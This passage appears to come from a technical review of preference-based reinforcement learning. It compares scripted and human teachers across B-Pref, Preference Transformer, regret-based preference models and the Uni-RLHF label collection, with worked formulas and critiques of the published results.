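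### What B-Pref leaves out

Lee and colleagues name three gaps, the first of which is the lack of image inputs. B-Pref's agents receive exact joint positions and similar numbers, while many real robots have to work from a camera. An agent that learns from images has to learn both what is in the picture and what the teacher wants, and a poor score wouldn't show which it had failed to learn.

B-Pref also has no sparse rewards, which come only with success. Every task gives partial credit at each step, so nearly every pair has a winner. With a sparse reward, both segments in most early pairs would total 0. Oracle, as B-Pref defines it, would then choose the second segment, because it chooses the first only if the first has a strictly higher total. The label would depend only on the order in which the program drew the segments. DERAIL's Branching task shows how hard learning becomes even when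 the teacher correctly reports such pairs as ties.

The remaining gap is whether a learned reward transfers to new conditions. It might work well for the robot that produced the training clips but fail for one with a heavier leg or a different starting position. Lee and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the task reward for agents trained with Oracle and found the two rewards reasonably well aligned. This comparison covers only the states those agents visit, and a new robot might visit others.

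### Teachers with specialities

B-Pref's teachers are equally reliable on any two pairs with the same rewards. People know some things better than others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, extended B-Pref by letting $\beta$ depend on the query. Each teacher $i$ has a speciality $c_i$, and its reliability falls off with distance from it:

$$\beta_i(\sigma^1, \sigma^2) = \exp\left(-\left\lVert b\left([g(\sigma^1), g(\sigma^2)] - c_i\right)\right\rVert^2\right)$$

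Here $g$ summarises a segment by one or more features, and $b$ sets how narrow the speciality is. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would make teachers more reliable further from their speciality.) Suppose $g$ measures speed, and one teacher knows slow walking while another knows running. Each can compare two clips from their own field, but both would be close to guessing when a slow clip is paired with a fast one, because that comparison is outside both fields.

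The researchers trained PEBBLE with four such teachers, five times per setting. On Walker-walk, it scored 259 when a randomly chosen teacher answered each query and 890 when the most reliable one did. On a pole-balancing task, the scores were 396 and 756. Preferring pairs of similar segments, which keeps queries within one speciality, raised the Walker-walk score to 950 but lowered the pole-balancing score to 580, perhaps because the reward model learns little from very similar segments. Selecting pairs by a mixture of similarity and disagreement gave 939 on Walker-walk and 794 on pole-balancing.

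These gains are an upper limit for a practical method, because the program looked up each teacher's true $\beta$, which no one can do with a person. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation. Random teachers gave more wrong answers than the best ones, and the earlier results show that wrong answers alone can ruin a run. A control group with the same total number of errors, spread evenly over all queries, would show how much the specialities matter.

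### Errors that depend on the clip

A person is more likely to confuse two similar clips than two different ones. Li and colleagues call errors of this sort feature-dependent noise, and they tested whether it does more harm than flipping the same share of labels at random. In their main kinds of noise, the flipped labels belong to pairs that are

- similar, measured by the distance between the raw segments or between compressed versions of them
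- different in some distracting feature, such as how hard the robot drives its joints
- nearly equal according to the current reward model
- close to equal for the reward model and also similar or distracting, with an adjustable weight for each part.

The main method tested was RIME, which is designed to find and correct wrong labels. RIME compares each label with the reward model's prediction, keeps labels that agree with it, and reverses those that strongly contradict it. Random flips are often easy to catch this way because many fall on pairs where the right answer is clear. Errors on close pairs are harder to detect because they look much like correct labels.

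On three walking and running tasks, RIME scored lower with the new kinds of noise than with random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons at a 10% error rate, 11 of 24 at 20%, 18 of 24 at 30%, and 16 of 24 at 40%. These counts include an artificial kind of noise that the researchers designed to get past RIME's filter. On Walker, that noise did less harm than random flips.

PEBBLE does not filter out label errors, and the pattern nearly disappears there. Its average return was lower with these errors than with random flips in 48 of 84 comparisons. Eleven of those 48 come from the combination of distracting features and model uncertainty, for which the researchers had chosen the weight separately for each task and error rate. Without that combination, the count is 37 of 72, about what one would expect if the location of the errors made no difference. The results are a good argument against judging an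 error filter only by random flips, but weaker evidence that these errors are worse for preference learning in general.

Some of these teachers also make errors unlike a person's. One version of the similarity noise flips a label with probability $\min(1, 1/d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the segments. If $d$ is less than 1, the teacher always gives the wrong answer, whereas a person who can't tell two segments apart would guess and be right half the time. The noise based on the reward model has the same flaw. It also makes the teacher wrong exactly where the learner is unsure, although a human labeller can't see the learner's predictions.

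Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to compare pairs of images. On pole balancing, the smallest of three models mislabelled 45.8% of pairs, yet the agent trained on its labels reached a return of -201, compared with -2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. Most of the model's errors were on nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm. The two larger models had error rates of only 7.0% and 0.8%, but agents trained on their labels did worse than agents trained with the same share of random flips. On a robot football task, only one of the three models produced labels that led to better results than random flips, and none of the agents solved the task. The researchers ran the larger models with only one seed, so the comparison between models is unreliable.

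### Teachers who want different things

All the teachers so far share one task reward, so if two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, simulated 30 users with different tastes. Each user weights three features of a robot's movement, such as stability, keeping direction and keeping to a target speed, and calls a single segment good if its weighted score is above 0.5. Suppose a segment scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on these features. Its weighted score is 0.68 for a user with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.33 for a user with those weights reversed, so the first user calls it good, the second calls it bad, and both labels are correct.

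PREC, the method in the paper, sorts users into a few groups and learns one reward for each group. Each user labelled 50 or 100 segments, too few to learn a reliable personal reward. Robots trained with three or five groups satisfied users more than robots trained on everyone's labels at once or on each user's labels alone. Kim and colleagues measured average satisfaction across all users and among the least satisfied 30%, so a method couldn't score well on both by ignoring a minority.

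They then added B-Pref's five imperfections, drawing one at random for each label. This changed 16% of the labels in one condition and 28% in another, and PREC largely kept its lead. But the imperfections contribute unequally, because of the same problem of scale. Scores here run from 0 to 1, so a perfect segment is only 0.5 above the threshold. With $\beta = 1$, the noisy user calls it good with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 62%, and every other segment gets a less reliable label. This user's labels are therefore close to random, although the same setting makes B-Pref's teacher nearly perfect on clear robot-arm pairs. The noisy user must account for about half of the changed labels in the milder condition.

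### Where the error rates come from

None of these error models was fitted to human answers. Lee and colleagues based theirs on general findings that people are irrational in various ways, and concede that perhaps no single teacher matches real behaviour exactly. Their settings of 1, 0.1 and 0.9 are convenient round numbers. Daniels-Koch and Freedman set their teachers' specialities by hand and suggest using real specialists in future work. Li and colleagues measured the error rates of vision-language models, whose mistakes may or may not resemble a person's, and leave user studies for later. Kim and colleagues adopt B-Pref's errors to make their simulated users more realistic and note that other researchers often do the same, but this repeated use is not evidence that people make these errors.

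It wouldn't be hard to check the Bradley-Terry part. A researcher could show people pairs with known task rewards and count how often they choose the segment with more. If they do so with probability $p$ when the totals differ by $\Delta$, then

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\Delta} \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If people are right 73% of the time at a difference of 4 points, $\beta$ is about 0.25, and the formula predicts 88% at 8 points. If people managed only 75% there, the curve would have the wrong shape, and no value of $\beta$ would fit both results. Showing some pairs twice would help to separate random slips from habits like a short memory, because only the slips should vary between showings. The measurement would still count a choice as an error when the person understood both clips but wanted something other than the task reward.

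## Do people and scripts give the same answers?

A scripted teacher can replace people without matching them on every query, as long as agents learn equally well from both. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this at Apple with a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand, walk or run. For each task, they trained some agents on answers from a crowd and others on answers from an oracle teacher. They scored all the agents by the task reward, which the oracle teacher also used to choose its answers.

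### Fifty people per pair

Training lasted 500,000 steps and largely followed PEBBLE. Nobody gave feedback for the first 10,000 steps, so the robot behaved the same way in every condition. Ten rounds of queries followed, 20,000 steps apart, with the last at step 190,000. In each round the crowd saw 200 pairs of clips, and 50 people judged each pair. They could pick either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label, and the researchers dropped pairs labeled "cannot tell", at most 27 in a round. They trained the reward model on 100 of the remaining pairs from each round, so each agent used 1,000 labels.

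In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers, an average of 138 each. At the speed of the 2017 contractors, giving that many answers to test one method on three tasks would take between 230 and 390 hours of work.

Metcalf and colleagues compared each agent with a reference agent trained directly on the task reward for the same number of steps. They divided the agent's task reward by the reference agent's and averaged this ratio over a stretch of training. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as the reference agent, even if neither had learned much yet.

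| Stage | Stand: people | Stand: script | Walk: people | Walk: script | Run: people | Run: script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round (separate test) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Up to the last round | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Whole run | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Up to the last round, agents with human labels and agents with scripted labels scored within 0.02 of each other on all three tasks. Afterwards, the agents with scripted labels did better on every task, by a wide margin on standing and a much smaller one on running.

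### Why people did better at first

After the first round, agents trained on different labels behave differently, so their teachers see different clips. The separate test in the top row avoids this problem by having the crowd and the script judge the same 173 usable pairs. The researchers trained a new agent on each set of labels for 20,000 steps, and the crowd's labels produced the better agent on all three tasks.

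The lead on running means little because the reference agent learns that task slowly and had probably learned very little by then, so almost any agent would have scored close to 1. The leads of 0.12 on standing and 0.18 on walking are more convincing, but they had vanished from the averages up to the last round.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early lead to ties. At this stage the robot mostly flails, and the crowd called many pairs equal. The oracle teacher never called a pair equal, because one flailing robot always collects slightly more reward than another. This explanation fits B-Pref's results on Quadruped, where agents learned more from a teacher that called close pairs equal than from its oracle teacher. If the explanation is right, a scripted teacher with a tie threshold might have matched the crowd, but Metcalf and colleagues tested only the oracle.

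On those first pairs, the crowd's label matched the script's 71% of the time for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. These figures overstate the disagreement, because the script gave no ties and so every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch. The 42% of running pairs that didn't match could include many ties and few real reversals. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that close agreement on labels isn't necessary for similar performance. Their evidence comes mainly from the running task, where the scores are least informative.

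### Agreement within the crowd

People disagreed with one another most at the start, when their labels were most useful. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P$ is how often two people give the same answer to a pair and $P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. It was about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last.

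Labels can be good despite a low kappa when 50 people vote on each pair. Suppose there are two possible answers, each right for half the pairs, and each person gives the right one 66% of the time. Two people then agree 55% of the time, so kappa is 0.1. But if their errors are independent, the majority of 50 is right about 99% of the time. With only one answer per pair, the error rate would be 34%. The study's results for "people" therefore apply to a crowd of 50, and a single labeller would probably do much worse.

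Metcalf and colleagues also ranked the first-round pairs by how much the crowd agreed on them, then trained agents on the top 100, the bottom 100 or a random 100.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random 100 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Bottom 100 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

They say that selecting for agreement doesn't meaningfully improve performance, but for walking it lowered the score by about a third. This may be because the pairs everyone agrees on are the obvious ones, and a reward model needs to be trained on the others too. The top and bottom groups also shared 27 pairs, because there were only 173 to choose from, so the effect of very low agreement may be larger than the table shows.

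### Why scripts did better later

Queries stopped after step 190,000, and each agent spent its remaining 310,000 steps maximising a fixed learned reward. Over those steps, the standing agent's score rose from 0.60 to 0.96 with scripted labels, but only from 0.59 to 0.61 with the crowd's labels.

On the standing task, the crowd increasingly preferred one clip to the other, and by the eighth round most pairs had high agreement. Metcalf and colleagues say of these votes that the choice seems to become easier during training. They also think people find it hard to compare clips once the robot is close to doing the task properly, but this doesn't fit the votes very well, because people who can't see a difference should call a tie or contradict one another.

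Standing was also the task where the crowd matched the script least, averaged over the rounds. When people agree with one another but not with the script, they seem more likely to share a different idea of good standing than to be unable to see the difference between the clips. They could also share a misperception, since the clips show the robot from outside while the script has exact measurements. Showing people some late pairs with a large difference in task reward and asking for their reasons would help separate these explanations.

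The published frames support the idea that the crowd's standards differed from those built into the task reward. In one frame, the agent that learned to walk from the crowd's labels has both feet off the ground, which technically counts as running, yet agents trained this way earned 80% of the reference agent's reward for walking. The agent that was supposed to run may never have had both feet in the air.

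### Is a script good enough for development?

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that researchers can use scripted labels to develop methods and to test which parts of a method matter. They expect findings from scripts to hold for people until the last round of feedback. This seems reasonable for catching faults or choosing settings early in a project. But benchmarks usually compare final performance, where the two sources of labels gave different results. An agent that looks nearly finished with a score of 0.96 from scripted labels may level off at 0.61 with labels from people.

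The study also covers only one simulated body and one learning method. Benchmarks exist to rank methods, and a drop in score with human labels would matter little for that purpose if every method lost about the same amount. A study of one method can't show whether they would. The ten repeats for each task are also less independent than they look, because the researchers drew their different sets of 100 pairs from the same labelled pool.

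### When the labellers are experts

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared three reward models using labels from people and from scripts, so we can check whether both kinds of label rank the models the same way. The ordinary model bases each step's reward only on the current state and action. The second has a memory, so a step's reward can also depend on earlier parts of the clip. Preference Transformer, their method, has a memory and also gives each step a weight $w_t$. It predicts preferences from the weighted sum $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$, so a few important moments can decide a comparison.

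The researchers themselves labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset. They trained agents offline with IQL on 12 datasets, eight times each. The table gives average normalised scores for the ant (a four-legged robot in a maze) and the hopping and walking robots, and average success rates in percent for the arm.

| Tasks | Labels | Ordinary model | Model with memory | Preference Transformer |
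|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Script | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Ant in a maze | People | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopper and walker2d | Script | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Hopper and walker2d | People | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Script | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Robot arm | People | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The two simpler models did better with scripted labels in 17 of 24 comparisons. Preference Transformer's averages changed much less between label sources. On hopper and walker2d, the label source also seems to change which model does best. The model with memory came first with scripted labels, while Preference Transformer came first with human labels.

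However, this reversal depends on one very noisy dataset. On hopper-medium-expert, Preference Transformer scored 39 with scripted labels and 69 with human ones, with standard deviations of about 30. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer would lead on these tasks by 94 to 85 with scripted labels and by 89 to 82 with human ones. The results show that scripted labels can make weak methods look better than human labels would, but it isn't clear that they change the ranking.

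The maze results need some caution too. An, Lee and colleagues left those mazes out of their tests in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) because of what they call "a crucial bug" in the environment.

### What the script misses

Kim and colleagues also compared the labels themselves and found that disagreement between people and the script was "quite high across all tasks". They attribute this to the script missing the context of a clip, and give three kinds of example:

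- **Direction.** An ant heading the wrong way can have as much reward as one heading for the goal.
- **Flipping.** The script prefers the ant nearer the goal even if it has landed on its back.
- **Falling.** The script judges a walking robot by the reward it has collected and ignores the fact that it is about to fall.

They conclude that benchmarks with scripted labels, including B-Pref, may not be enough, and call for a new benchmark designed for learning from preferences.

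The examples are persuasive, but the labellers had written instructions for these cases. They were told to give lower priority to an ant robot that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer, and to a walker2d robot that was about to fall, even if it had travelled further. Some of the disagreement comes from giving the people and the script different rules. A programmer could add many of those rules to the script, at least for these robots, but that would take separate engineering for each task, which learning from preferences is supposed to avoid.

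The script may also add to the disagreement because it always picks a winner, while the labellers could choose a neutral answer. Kim and colleagues describe the task reward in the ant mazes as zero except near the goal, but in their example the script picks an ant because it is closer to the goal. If the script did use the reward they describe, most of its answers would be arbitrary, as Oracle's would be with any sparse reward.

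Kim and colleagues chose labellers who were experts on the robots and the tasks, because they expected crowd workers to give noisier answers. They left crowdsourcing to future work, and Yuan and colleagues later used it in Uni-RLHF.

### A method that did worse with scripted labels

An and colleagues found the opposite in one case. Their method, DPPO, has no reward model and instead trains the agent to act more like the clips a person would prefer than like the ones they would reject. They compared it with Preference Transformer, which they ran with two offline algorithms, IQL and CQL. With human labels on six running, hopping and walking datasets, DPPO averaged 78.8, compared with 67.8 for Preference Transformer with IQL and 62.2 with CQL.

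With scripted labels, DPPO and the IQL version scored about the same as before, but the CQL version did much worse. An and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable. The IQL and CQL versions have the same kind of reward model, so the effect of the label source must depend partly on the algorithm that uses the learned reward.

This doesn't change the ranking, because the CQL version comes last with either kind of label. But scripted labels alone would make CQL look much worse than it was with human labels.

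### A close match in 2026

The most recent comparison finds only a small difference. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs very few labels. It uses a neural network trained on videos of everyday human activity to measure how similar two clips are, then copies preferences from labelled clips to similar unlabelled ones. In the main experiments, the method uses ten labelled pairs per dataset to label thousands of others.

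The table shows their results with scripted and human labels. The last column, from another of their experiments, gives IQL's scores when every reward is zero. The first three rows are normalised scores and the next four are success rates on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks.

| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
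| walker2d-medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| door-open | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| drawer-open | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| plate-slide | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| sweep-into | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

(Luu and colleagues announce six datasets but list seven. They also print the same scripted result, 57.6 ± 5.4, for plate-slide and sweep-into. Their main results give 57.6 ± 7.4 for sweep-into, so only the spread is wrong and the averages are unaffected.)

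Most of the gap comes from walker2d-medium-expert. Without it, the averages are 73.7 for scripted labels and 72.9 for human ones. That dataset is a poor test of labels because the agent scores 100.7 on it with no reward. The agent scored lower with human labels than without any, which suggests the labels led to a misleading reward. Kim and colleagues' agents scored 108 to 110 on the same dataset with the full set of 100 human labels, so the low score may be due to the small number of labels.

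On the robot arm, four people with no background in robotics gave the labels, and the results were nearly identical to those from scripted labels. This is encouraging, but with only ten pairs, people had few chances to disagree with a script. If they disagreed with it on one pair in five on average, they would still match it on all ten about 11% of the time, and would typically differ on two.

The table also leaves out the dataset where scripted labels did worst. Luu and colleagues used human labels for hopper-medium-replay even in their main results, because scripted labels "remain ineffective" there with every method they compared, even when there were many of them. Including a scripted score for it could have put human labels ahead on average. On the same dataset, all three of Kim and colleagues' reward models did better with scripted labels. Both groups used IQL and 100-step clips, so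 something else in the setup must matter. A single laboratory's comparison of label sources is therefore weak evidence about a dataset.

### Judging where a clip leads

Many of the disagreements may arise because a script only adds up the reward inside a clip, while a person also considers what the behaviour is likely to lead to. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

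Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward an agent can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards. If chance plays no part in the environment, the regret of a segment that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_H$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t + V^*(s_H)\right)$$

The part in brackets is the reward collected so far plus the most reward the agent can still collect. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step and the goal is five steps away. One robot takes two steps towards the goal, and another takes two steps away from it.

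| Segment | Total reward | Best return from the start | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | -2 | -5 | -3 | -5 - (-2 - 3) = 0 |
| Two steps away from it | -2 | -5 | -7 | -5 - (-2 - 7) = 4 |

A script that compares total reward scores the two segments equally, but nearly any person would prefer the first. The regret model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces total reward with negative regret, so it predicts a preference for the first segment with probability $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98%.

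Regret also explains the case of the falling robot. In Knox and colleagues' example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends, and another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first car has more reward because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it also has much more regret because a crash is unavoidable. Similarly, an ant on its back can be close to the goal but unlikely to reach it.

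When outcomes depend on chance, the formula above would reward luck. Knox and colleagues therefore define the regret of each step as $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then behaves as well as possible. In DERAIL's RiskyPath task, the safe path returns 4 and the shortcut returns -247.5 on average, so taking the shortcut has a regret of 251.5 even when the agent gets lucky. An oracle teacher comparing whole episodes would prefer the lucky shortcut, which returns 5, to the safe path.

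The two models give the same answer when outcomes are not random and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The difference therefore comes largely from cutting behaviour into short clips, which nearly all the benchmarks do to save labelling time.

### Evidence for regret

Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world where an agent moves between squares and each move has a fixed result. The regret model predicted people's choices better than a model based on total reward. Agents trained on rewards fitted with the regret model also tended to do better at the task.

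They also prove that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, while answers based on total reward are not always enough, for example when episodes can have different lengths. Adding 1 point to every step changes whether an agent should prolong an episode or end it, but it doesn't change which of two equally long segments has the higher total. In DERAIL's EarlyTerm tasks, total reward gave only ties. A teacher judging by regret could have answered the queries, because it would prefer a step that stays in the episode when steps are worth 1 and a step that ends it when they are worth -1.

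### Objections to the regret model

Judging by regret requires knowing what good behaviour looks like. Anyone can count the squares to the goal in a grid world, but judging which of two stumbling robots is better placed to start walking is much harder. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that people judge by regret is less plausible when they know less about the task. It may therefore fail early in training, when the clips show mostly aimless movement.

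Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or the design of the labelling interface can influence which they choose. If so, no single model is right for all human labels. Their participants were trained before they answered, so untrained crowd workers judging a walking robot might behave differently.

Total reward is also much easier to compute. Calculating a segment's regret under a candidate reward function requires the best possible return under that function, so a program has to solve a reinforcement learning problem again whenever the candidate changes. Knox and colleagues use an approximation, but Kim and colleagues point out that it adds assumptions and that the tests were in simple grid worlds. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) accepts that regret fits human preferences better but says total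 reward remains appealing because it is simpler to learn with and has more research behind it.

Preference Transformer offers another explanation for the same disagreements, that people give extra weight to striking moments. A fall is striking and also sets the robot back a lot, so it fits either explanation. A better test would be a robot that stumbles dramatically and recovers at once. People should mark it down heavily if they give extra weight to striking moments, but only slightly if they judge by regret, because it lost little time.

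Another objection is that using the wrong model may do little harm. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people judge by regret but the method assumes they judge by total reward. The method then learns approximately the negative of each step's regret and treats it as a reward. In the example with the goal five steps away, a step towards the goal would get 0 and a step away would get -2. An agent that maximises this reward heads straight for the goal, and its task becomes easier because it can choose well by looking only at the next step.

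The best action in each state should get exactly 0, but approximation errors can make the learned values along some loop add up to slightly more than 0. The agent can then gain by going round the loop forever instead of finishing the task. Knox and colleagues found that the mistake does little damage if the method prevents this looping. That may explain why methods built on total reward have worked with real people since 2017.

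This defends the learning methods better than it defends the scripts. A method can cope with labels based on regret, but a script that adds up reward never produces them, so a benchmark built on such a script doesn't test whether the method copes. B-Pref could add a scripted teacher that labels by regret, without involving people. Knox and colleagues generated such labels by program for their small artificial tasks. B-Pref already trains an agent on the task reward for reference, and that agent's estimates of future return could serve as a rough $V^*$. The teacher would then mark down a robot that is about to fall, as Kim and colleagues' labellers did, without needing a rule about falling.

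## Collections of human labels across many environments

Even a script that labelled behaviour by regret would rely on a programmer's guess about how people judge. For Uni-RLHF, Yuan and colleagues instead paid crowd workers to label behaviour from 30 datasets and published the labels, so other researchers can train on human answers without hiring anyone. Smaller collections also exist, and papers from 2025 and 2026 reuse them. However, most of these labels are for D4RL recordings, and many of those recordings let an agent do well with almost any reward.

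### From a recording to a label

Uni-RLHF consists of a web platform for labelling, the labels themselves and code for learning from them. Yuan and colleagues describe a platform on which a query sampler first chooses the segments to show. It can pick them at random, by the disagreement rule, by favouring an online agent's recent behaviour, or by a rule the researcher writes. The interface plays the segments next to a description of the task, and a person answers by selecting, dragging or marking a frame. The program then converts the answer to a standard format and saves it in a shared database, which lets many people work at once.

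About 100 workers aged 18 to 45, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, provided the labels. For each task they received written rules for judging and five example pairs that the researchers had labelled and explained. For the Atari games, the researchers also asked them to play for at least ten minutes first. The researchers checked the workers' labels against a small set they had labelled themselves, discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold, and rewrote the task descriptions when they noticed common problems.

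Each dataset has 2,000 queries, except one with 4,000, for a total of 62,000. The clips last four seconds for the walking robots and two to three and a half seconds for most other tasks. The list of datasets includes six for Adroit, a simulated robot hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The results include three more Adroit datasets, which contain recordings of an expert agent. These three appear in neither the list nor the workers' instructions, so it isn't clear where their crowd labels came from.

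Yuan and colleagues also compared query samplers, using 100 labels per dataset, and reported that choosing queries by disagreement beat choosing them at random. This test is hard to trust because two of its three maze scores exactly match scores from the main experiments, including the standard deviations, and one of those main scores came from a different learning algorithm.

### Five kinds of feedback

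The platform accepts comparisons, ratings, attributes, boxes and keypoints. The reward model fits the comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry formula.

A rating puts a single segment into a category such as bad, average or good. The reward model rescales the segment's learned total $R$ to between 0 and 1, divides that range at boundaries $b_0, b_1, \dots, b_n$, and predicts category $i$ with probability

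$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-(R-b_i)(R-b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-(R-b_j)(R-b_{j+1})}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative only when $R$ lies between the two boundaries, so the category that contains $R$ is the most likely. The paper omits the minus sign from the exponent, which would make that category the least likely. With three equal categories and $R = 0.5$, the formula gives "average" a probability of 36% and the other two 32% each. This is close to guessing, so the formula would need a scaling factor to fit people who rate consistently.

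For attribute feedback, a worker compares two clips on each of several attributes. For a two-legged walker, these were speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and humanness. A model learns from these answers to give every clip a strength between 0 and 1 on each attribute. A user then sets target strengths for the style they want, and the program labels the clip closer to the target as the better one.

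Suppose segment A has a speed of 0.9 and a height of 0.2, while segment B has a speed of 0.6 and a height of 0.5. For a target of (1.0, 0.5), A is 0.32 away and B is 0.40 away, so A is preferred. For a target of (0.5, 0.5), A is 0.50 away and B is 0.10 away, so B is preferred. One set of human answers can therefore be used to train for many goals, whereas an ordinary comparison applies only to the goal the worker had in mind.

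The researchers changed the targets every 200 steps during a run, and the walker's speed and torso height changed accordingly. They also showed five people three clips made with humanness targets of 0.1, 0.6 and 1. All five correctly identified the most human clip, and four correctly identified the least human. The test is small, with only three clips, but it measures humanness, for which nobody has a task reward.

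A box marks an object that matters for the decision. On Atari, a detector first draws a box around every object, and the worker deletes the boxes around irrelevant ones. The program turns the remaining boxes into a map of important areas and gives it to the agent as an extra layer of the image.

Keypoints are the most important moments in a clip, such as picking up a key or turning a corner. A model learns to predict the nearest keypoint from the current state, and the agent receives that prediction as a subgoal. On two D4RL mazes, adding these subgoals raised the score of TD3BC, an offline algorithm that combines learning from rewards with imitation, from 59.5 to 131.7 and from 97.1 to 150.6. The agents seem to have kept the task reward too. If so, the experiment shows that keypoints can supplement a reward but doesn't test whether they can replace one.

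Yuan and colleagues give training formulas for ratings and boxes but no results. They tested comparisons on dozens of datasets, attributes on one robot, and keypoints on two mazes. No two types of feedback were tested on the same task, so the results can't show which type helps an agent learn most per hour of a person's time. The researchers list measuring this as future work.

### People, scripts and task rewards side by side

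For comparisons, Yuan and colleagues trained agents offline on the crowd's labels, on a scripted teacher's labels and on the task reward. The table gives the results with their simpler reward model, which scores each step separately. The D4RL rows show normalised scores and the driving row shows the success rate, both with IQL. The Atari rows show game points with a version of CQL. Every score is an average over three seeds.

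| Tasks | Script | Crowd | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 73.7 | 73.3 | 81.6 |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.2 |
| Adroit hand (9 datasets) | 53.5 | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| Driving (3 scenarios) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Boxing | 62.4 | 64.5 | 78.2 |
| Breakout | 3.0 | 33.5 | 79.9 |
| Enduro | 189.5 | 191.5 | 196.9 |
| Pong | 18.5 | 18.6 | 14.5 |
| Q*bert | 8,171 | 11,302 | 11,013 |

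Yuan and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback is competitive with training on well-designed task rewards. The average scores support this, but the individual scores vary much more than the averages suggest.

On locomotion, the script's labels did better on seven of the nine datasets, mostly by a few points. The crowd's labels did as well overall because they scored 17 points higher on hopper-medium-replay, reaching 87.1. With the same labels, replacing the simpler reward model with a transformer modelled on Preference Transformer lowered the score on that dataset to 22.7. The standard deviations are 6.1 and 0.8, so an unlucky seed doesn't explain the drop.

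The choice of offline algorithm matters as much. These are the published locomotion averages:

| Algorithm | Simple model, script | Simple model, crowd | Transformer, script | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With TD3BC, the crowd's labels are 23 points worse than the script's for one reward model and 8 points better for the other. Someone who tested only one reward model could have concluded that crowd labels are better or worse than scripted ones, depending on which model they used.

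A few of the underlying scores also look like copying errors. On each of the three walker2d datasets, IQL and TD3BC have the same task-reward score and standard deviation to the second decimal. On hopper-medium-replay, IQL with scripted labels and the transformer scores 64.42 ± 21.52, exactly the same as TD3BC with the task reward.

### Good labels on weak datasets

Adding human labels to a dataset doesn't make it a useful benchmark if an agent does well on it with a reward of zero. If the agent scores about the same with human labels, scripted labels and no reward, its scores can't be used to judge either kind of label.

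Yuan and colleagues didn't run their agents with constant rewards, but other laboratories ran IQL with zero reward on some of the same datasets. On hopper-medium, Li and colleagues got 53.1 with zero reward, compared with 50.8 for the crowd's labels in Uni-RLHF. On walker2d-medium-expert, Luu and colleagues got 100.7 with zero reward, compared with 109.4 for the crowd's labels. The set-ups differ, so a gap of a few points means little, but 2,000 human answers can't have added much on either dataset. Uni-RLHF has ordinary comparisons for 29 datasets, none of which is among the five that Shin and colleagues selected for testing reward learning.

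Yuan and colleagues left out expert Atari recordings because, they say, learning from them requires only good imitation and no reward learning. But they kept three medium-expert datasets for locomotion and reported results on three expert datasets for the robot hand.

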